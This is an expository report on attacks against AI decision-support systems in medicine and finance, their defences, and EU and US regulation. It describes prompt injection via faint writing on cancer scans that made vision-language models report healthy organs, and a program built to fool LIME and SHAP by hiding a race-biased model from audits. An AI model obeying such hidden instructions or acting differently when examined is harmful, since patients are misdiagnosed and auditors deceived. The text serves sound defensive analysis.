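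Images can also carry instructions. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested models on 18 images of confirmed cancers, including scans, photographs of skin and microscope slides. They added an instruction, either in the text of the request or in writing on an image, to report that the organ looked healthy. Some of the writing was tiny or almost the same colour as its background.

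| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint writing on a scan worked about as well as obvious writing against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well against the two Claude models. All four were general-purpose models from 2024 that missed many cancers even without an attack, so a hospital should not have relied on them for this task anyway. But the attack was simple. Hospitals routinely receive scans from outside practices, sometimes on a disc, and anyone who handles the images before they arrive could add the writing.

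### Attacks on the user's trust

An attack on decision support succeeds only if it changes what the user does. *Position* reports that researchers have largely ignored this. Of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025, only nine dealt meaningfully with human factors.

The physician in the earlier example gets 70 of 100 cases right alone and 79 with a system that gets 80 right. When her first answer is right and the advice is wrong, she keeps her answer 40% of the time. If an attacker corrupts the advice in ten of the cases that she and the system would both have got right, she keeps her answer in four and changes it in six, so her total falls from 79 to 73. If she notices the errors and stops using the system altogether, her total falls to 70, nine fewer than before the attack, so the loss of trust does more harm than the false advice alone.

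By contrast, an attacker who wants particular wrong decisions, such as approval of a false claim, has to keep the user's trust and limit the attack to a few cases. *Position* simulated such attacks and found that more frequent attacks were not always more effective, because the simulated users stopped relying on the system. No people took part, and the result depends on the paper's assumptions about how trust rises and falls.

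A user can sometimes catch a corrupted answer by checking it against other evidence. For example, a dermatologist who examines the patient can still diagnose a mole correctly even if an attacker has imperceptibly altered the photograph of it. But Finlayson and colleagues point out that even experts can't say for certain whether some moles are cancerous. An attacker who alters only borderline images could change many decisions without any one of them looking wrong.

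In the earlier experiments on automation bias, researchers deliberately gave people wrong advice, and the results suggest that many users would follow a corrupted answer. There is less direct evidence. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tested adversarial images on a diagnostic model and human readers, but did not establish how such images affect radiologists' own diagnoses.

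A human check also fails if the case reaches the human too late. Some hospitals use models to decide which scans a radiologist should read first. If a hidden instruction makes the model call a scan with cancer healthy, that scan could move to the back of the queue, and the radiologist might not see it for days.

### Explanations that hide a model's reasons

A company can also manipulate an explanation to make a bad model look acceptable. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of a record, and many of those copies don't resemble any real person. For example, an altered loan application might describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

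The researchers built a program that tried to recognise such artificial records. When a record looked real, the program used a biased model, which in one test based its decisions on the defendant's race. When a record looked artificial, the program used a harmless model that relied on an unrelated feature. LIME and SHAP then often attributed the decisions to the unrelated feature, although race still determined the decisions about real people.

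The attacker here is the system's developer or owner, perhaps a company that wants to pass an audit. An auditor who changes one fact in an application and watches the score could also be deceived, if the program detects that the altered application is artificial and scores it without the usual bias. Comparing the program's decisions about real people is safer, because the bias has no effect unless it appears in those decisions. An interpretable model also prevents the deception, provided the company uses the model it has published.

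### Documented attacks

People manipulate the inputs of automated systems. Spammers add innocent words to their messages to get past filters, and researchers first formally described adversarial inputs in 2004 by studying spam. Upcoding is also widespread. But when Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019, nobody had found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. The studies of medical images, poisoned training data and prompt injection described above were all laboratory demonstrations.

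Some evidence of real attacks comes from finance. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* surveyed 14 people, most of them security specialists. Five (36%) reported directly encountering threats such as model evasion or data poisoning, and another eight knew of such threats but had not experienced them. Four had encountered misuse of chatbots or other automated systems that customers use.

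The survey can't show how common attacks are. The participants were volunteers, only eight of them worked in finance, and their answers did not establish how serious the incidents were or whether the attacks succeeded. In separate interviews in early 2025, one team leader said he would not rely on AI for high-stakes monitoring without clear safeguards against poisoning and manipulation. Another participant complained that nobody tells users when a tool was last retrained. Without that information, staff would find it hard to tell an attack from an ordinary fault.

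The lack of documented attacks in medicine is only weak evidence that they don't happen, because a subtle attack looks like an ordinary mistake, and a hospital that never checks for altered images will not find any.

A hospital might still prefer to wait for clearer evidence before paying for defences. Finlayson and colleagues see a case for waiting, because early rules might guard against the wrong threat and slow down useful systems. They think that keeping vulnerable algorithms out of hospitals until they are secure could do more harm than good. But hospital software is hard to change later, so they suggest starting with modest precautions.

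### Making the model harder to fool

In adversarial training, developers alter inputs to fool their own model while they train it, and teach it the right answer for each altered input. In the example with 1,000 inputs, an attacker can move the score by at most 0.01 times the sum of the weights' sizes, or 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. Adversarial training favours smaller weights. If the sum fell to 50, the same attack could move the score by at most 0.5.

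The disadvantage is that many small weights may carry useful information. A model that ignores a faint texture is harder to fool, but it may miss a melanoma that only the texture reveals. Finlayson and colleagues report that general defences available in 2019 materially reduced accuracy. If adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 90% to 85%, it causes 500 more wrong diagnoses among 10,000 patients. Assuming all errors do equal harm, the training is worth using only if it prevents more than 500 successful attacks among those patients.

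Adversarial training also takes much more computing, because developers have to calculate new attacks on each image repeatedly. It mainly protects against the kinds of alteration included in training, so a model that can withstand faint noise may still fail if someone rotates the image.

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and gives the most common answer. If an attacker changes the original only slightly, the noisy copies will mostly look like those the model would have seen anyway, so the vote can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

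radius = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and pA and pB are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies as benign and 10% as malignant, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

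To measure an attack against this radius, we square the change to each input, add up the squares and take the square root. Changing 1,000 inputs by 0.01 each gives √(1,000 × 0.01²), or about 0.32, so the guarantee covers it. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, and changing each by 0.01 gives 3.9, six times the radius. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, the guarantee covers an equal change to every input only if each changes by less than half a step.

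Developers can increase the radius by adding more noise, but this hides details the model needs and makes its answers less consistent. The system also has to run the model hundreds or thousands of times for each image. It estimates the two probabilities from these runs, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee covers only the stability of the answer, so if the model mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole, smoothing may make that mistake very stable.

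### Protecting the data

A hospital can also make it harder to tamper with the input. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a camera or scanner could compute a digital fingerprint, called a hash, as soon as it takes an image. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so an insurer could later detect an altered file by comparing its hash with the original one. This would stop the dermatologist from editing a photograph, but not from turning the camera or sticking a patch on the lens. The hashes also need secure storage, which many hospitals would have to build.

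Developers can protect training data by recording its provenance, meaning where each item came from and who changed it. If a source turns out to be false, they can remove everything it supplied and retrain the model. They can also train only on sources they have checked, but this leaves them with less data. Provenance doesn't prove that a document is true, since a fraudulent study in a respected journal would still have a complete and accurate record.

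Prompt injection is harder to prevent at the source because a system has to read letters, notes and scans from outside, but developers can limit what this material can influence. A system that can open only the current patient's record can't list everyone with HIV, even if it follows a hidden instruction to do so. If a system can draft a prescription but not send it, a physician has time to notice a mistake.

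Limits on what a system can access and do protect records and prevent unauthorised actions, but they protect the system's advice less. A system needs no special access to follow an attacker's instruction to call a scan healthy, because describing the scan is already its job.

### Checking the answer independently

Another program can check the advice before the user sees it. Alber and colleagues built one that compares a language model's statements with a knowledge graph (a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases). According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, it caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Harmful responses are probably rarer in ordinary use than in the test, so a larger share of the flagged responses would be harmless.

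A check is most useful when the attack can't affect it. Two checks that each miss 10% of bad answers will together miss only about 1% if their failures are unrelated, but up to 10% if the same attack defeats both. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model look for malicious content and correct the first copy's answer. This did not help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, probably because the second copy was reading the same hidden instruction. Telling the models to behave ethically worked only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reducing the attack success rate from 65% to 28%.

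Simple rules may do better for known dangers. A rule that checks the record directly for a pregnancy and blocks thalidomide if it finds one would have stopped the worst advice in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. HELP made this kind of check on new drugs decades ago. But someone has to write and maintain each rule, and no set of rules will cover every harmful recommendation.

### When other remedies make attacks easier

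Several remedies for other shortcomings give attackers new opportunities. Frequent retraining, for example, gives an attacker regular chances to influence a model. Suppose a fraud detector flags any payment more than 50% above a customer's average for the previous month. A criminal who raises the payments by 10% a month will never trigger it, and after a year the payments will be three times as large. A detector that kept the first month's average would catch him after five months, but it would also flag honest customers whose spending had grown.

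*Security Issues, Dangers and Implications of Smart Information Systems (SIS)*, an overview from the European research project SHERPA, warns that test results may be highly unreliable for a system that learns almost continuously. A bank can reduce the risk by testing every new version on a fixed set of old cases, including known attacks, and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

Hospitals may often be too slow to install security fixes. Finlayson and colleagues note that most American hospitals were still using a 1978 edition of the standard disease codes in 2013, although a revision had appeared in 1990. At that pace, a weakness in a widely used model could last for years. Hospitals therefore need a way to install urgent fixes quickly without letting unchecked new training data into the model.

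Detailed explanations can help an attacker understand a model. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a weighted sum of 20 facts plus a fixed base. Someone who sees only the scores needs 21 well-chosen applications to work out the 20 weights and the base. If the bank also shows how many points each fact contributed, one application can be enough. Applicants can use this information to improve their finances, or to work out which false statement would help them most.

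Keeping a model secret is a poor defence, because the attacks on medical images often worked without access to the model, and secrecy would also stop auditors from finding mistakes. A bank can instead base its decisions on facts it can verify. Rudin's short list of rules for predicting arrests is fully public, but a defendant can't easily change his age or his number of past offences.

Letting users add facts in ordinary sentences gives an attacker another place to put instructions. Passing uncertain cases to a person can create a different weakness, because an attacker who makes the system uncertain about everything could give the staff more cases than they can review.

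SHERPA warns that close monitoring for security can reduce users' privacy and that some responses to attacks can limit their autonomy. In the finance study, employees used public chatbots for quick tasks despite their employers' restrictions, and this use could leak confidential details of an incident. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* recommends giving employees an approved tool that removes sensitive details and logs its use, and switching off unneeded AI features that came with other software.

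## What does the law require of these systems?

Developers and hospitals can choose whether to adopt most of the remedies described so far, but the law increasingly requires some of them. In the European Union, most of these requirements come from the AI Act, a general law passed in 2024. The United States has no comparable federal law, so the requirements for a clinical system depend largely on whether it counts as a medical device.

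### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, which include employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The list covers programs that score loan applicants and very likely the Copenhagen system that listens to emergency calls. It does not cover software that only looks for fraudulent payments, because the Act excludes fraud detection from the credit category.

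The Act also classes AI as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an independent assessment before sale. Clinical systems mostly become high-risk this way, because EU law treats software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a medical device and usually requires such an assessment. The Act does not cover systems that armed forces use only for military purposes.

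The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The original deadlines were 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* sets out. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and official guidelines that companies need.

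Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also mentions a grace period for older systems. In general, a system already on the market at the new date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply either way. This could give companies a reason not to update old models, which would then go out of date.

### Duties on developers and users

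Article 13 deals mainly with opacity and brittleness. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the developer's instructions to state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. MYCIN's instructions would probably have had to mention that its drug statistics came from a single hospital. The developer must make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, but the article does not expressly require an interpretable model or a SHAP chart.

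*Article 14*, the human oversight provision in the European Commission's text, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly, particularly for systems that make recommendations to a human decision-maker. The developer can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the hospital or bank using it to carry out. Another article requires the hospital or bank to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job.

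Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Lewis Silkin's *AI contracts* lists the weaknesses that developers must address where appropriate, including data poisoning and adversarial examples (also called model evasion). An instruction hidden in a referral letter seems to fit Article 15's description of inputs designed to make a model err, although the article does not name prompt injection. Article 15 applies less clearly when the attacker is the system's own developer, as with the program that fooled LIME and SHAP, because its cybersecurity duty mainly concerns unauthorised third parties.

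*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes such attacks from non-adversarial failures, which often come from dataset shift. Article 15 covers both. If a system keeps learning in use, its developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. But the article sets no minimum accuracy, so a model that misses 40% of cases could be lawful if that accuracy is appropriate for its purpose and the developer discloses it in the instructions.

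### A right to an explanation

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision, such as a loan refusal, that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which a bank could do without explaining any of the model's weights.

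The right covers most uses in Annex III but not medical devices as such, so a patient usually cannot invoke it over a sepsis alert. Its starting date is also less clear than the others. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date stayed at 2 August 2026, but the right depends on a classification whose rules apply later.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right to information about decisions based solely on automated processing. The research programme AlgoSoc therefore expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect. It could still matter for decision support, because it also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right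 to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

A decision can fall under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions even when a human makes it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A bank whose staff simply follow the score may therefore owe applicants an explanation.

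The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good. An expert appointed by that court thought she needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores that Dun & Bradstreet had calculated by the same rule over a year.

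The Court of Justice ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to tell the woman whose credit it had assessed what procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A counterfactual explanation, telling her how far different data would have changed the result, could be enough. A post hoc approximation that misdescribes the model would be harder to reconcile with the words "actually applied", though the court did not discuss particular methods.

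A company cannot refuse disclosure just because its formula is secret. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must show the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

### When American law treats software as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Since 2016, the law has exempted clinical decision support that meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

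- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Advice to patients does not qualify.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

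A program that classifies photographs of skin lesions fails the first criterion. A program that recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics can go unregulated in practice. MYCIN did something close to this. But if the same program also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would be a device.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the inputs and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data. Machine learning is acceptable in principle, and trade secrecy does not excuse developers from providing the background information.

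In one of FDA's examples, a program suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The professional has enough time and training to assess the program's advice, but cannot tell exactly which information it used, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. FDA therefore treats the program as a device.

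The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and corrects a version issued on 6 January, which replaced the guidance of 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recalls that critics had accused FDA of adding conditions that Congress never wrote. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, and that the agency did not ask for public comment first.

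FDA still considers software that gives one specific answer to be a device. Under the revision, however, it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The revision also moved the question of urgency to the fourth criterion. A professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and FDA states, citing a single conference paper from 2004, that automation bias increases when people are rushed.

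A more basic problem is that the test depends on whether a professional *can* review the basis for a recommendation, but in many experiments people who saw reasons followed wrong advice just as often as people who did not. Software that passes the test can reach hospitals without FDA first checking its accuracy. The guidance is also not binding, so a developer may argue for another reading of the statute.

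### Permission for changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to an authorised device, which discourages retraining. A December 2022 law lets FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application if it follows the plan.

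For a sepsis model, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain the model every year on recent patients, but release the new version only if it catches at least as many cases as the old one in every department. The plan would not cover using the model to detect strokes as well.

The AI Act similarly does not require a new assessment for changes that the developer specified at the first one, but Article 13 requires the instructions to list them. Under either law, an update could pass every planned test and still make new errors that users do not expect, unless the plan also sets a minimum level of compatibility with the old version.

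### A sepsis alert under both laws

Suppose a company wants to sell a learned model that reads patients' records and alerts a nurse when the estimated risk of sepsis crosses a threshold. FDA treats the software in an almost identical example as a device, because it produces a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. The company would therefore normally need FDA's authorisation first. The same would be true if the company replaced the model with a short list of readable rules.

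In the EU, the alert would most likely be high-risk as a medical device, with duties from August 2028.

| Provision | What it could mean for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Article 13 | The company states how many cases the model catches, what share of its alarms are correct, which definition of sepsis it used and where the model does worse, such as in intensive care. |
| Article 14 | Staff can dismiss an alert, and they learn that the absence of an alert does not rule out sepsis. |
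| Article 15 | The company tests the model for dataset shift and corrupted records. If the model keeps learning, the company accounts for patients who stayed well because staff acted on an alert. |
| Article 86 | The patient usually has no right to an explanation, because the alert is not on the Annex III list. |

These duties would help a hospital compare products but would not settle every dispute about accuracy. Epic and its critics disagreed partly over how to define sepsis, and Article 13 does not prescribe a definition.

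### Can a reviewer do what the law assumes?

Article 14 relies on people to notice and correct errors. Ben Green questioned this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a nominal reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and takes the blame for mistakes caused by the agency or its supplier.

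Green would shift the burden to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach as an alternative to relying on individual reviewers.

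The experiments on automation bias support Green's first conclusion. Wrong advice misled some physicians who had completed a course on evaluating AI output critically, so awareness is not enough. But human reviewers can be useful even if they miss many errors. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it. A reviewer may also know a fact that the system lacks, or give the affected person someone to appeal to. Moreover, Green studied government algorithms, and a clinician who examines the patient often has more independent evidence than an official who sees only a file and a score.

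Johann Laux offers a different answer in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives, but would keep human oversight and subject the overseers to checks, for example by requiring them to justify their decisions and by having groups make some decisions. This would cost more, and a group under time pressure can approve a system's recommendations without scrutiny, just as an individual can.

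Much depends on how regulators check compliance, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem. An inspector could easily confirm that a hospital has an override button and a training course, but a physician with both could still give up correct answers when the system's advice is wrong. A more informative test would mix known errors into past cases and measure how often staff reject them, as the experiments did. Regulators would then have to decide what rejection rate is good enough, which would be difficult but would at least address the failure Article 14 is meant to prevent.

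### Who is liable when the advice is followed or overridden?

American courts generally judge a clinician by the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent colleague would have done in the same situation. A clinician can therefore be liable for following a computer's bad advice, and is not automatically negligent for overriding good advice. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this standard encourages physicians to use AI mainly to confirm standard care, even when unusual advice would be better for the patient.

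Jurors may see it somewhat differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. Accepting a recommendation of standard care reduced the physician's risk of liability, but rejecting a recommendation of non-standard care gave no similar protection. Participants responded individually to short written scenarios, so a real jury that had heard expert witnesses might decide otherwise.

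A sepsis alert illustrates the double bind that Woods described. Most of the patients whom the updated Epic model flagged did not have sepsis, so a nurse may reasonably doubt any single alert. But a lawsuit will concern a patient who did have sepsis, and the computer will have logged that she dismissed the warning. Evidence of the false alarm rate could help her defence, but it could also lead the court to ask why the hospital chose that threshold, since a hospital can be liable for its own negligence as well as its employees' mistakes.

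Patients may also sue the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient must show that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once she shows that it is likely, so the manufacturer bears some of the risk of an opaque system. The directive does not cover the clinician's own mistakes, which national law still governs.
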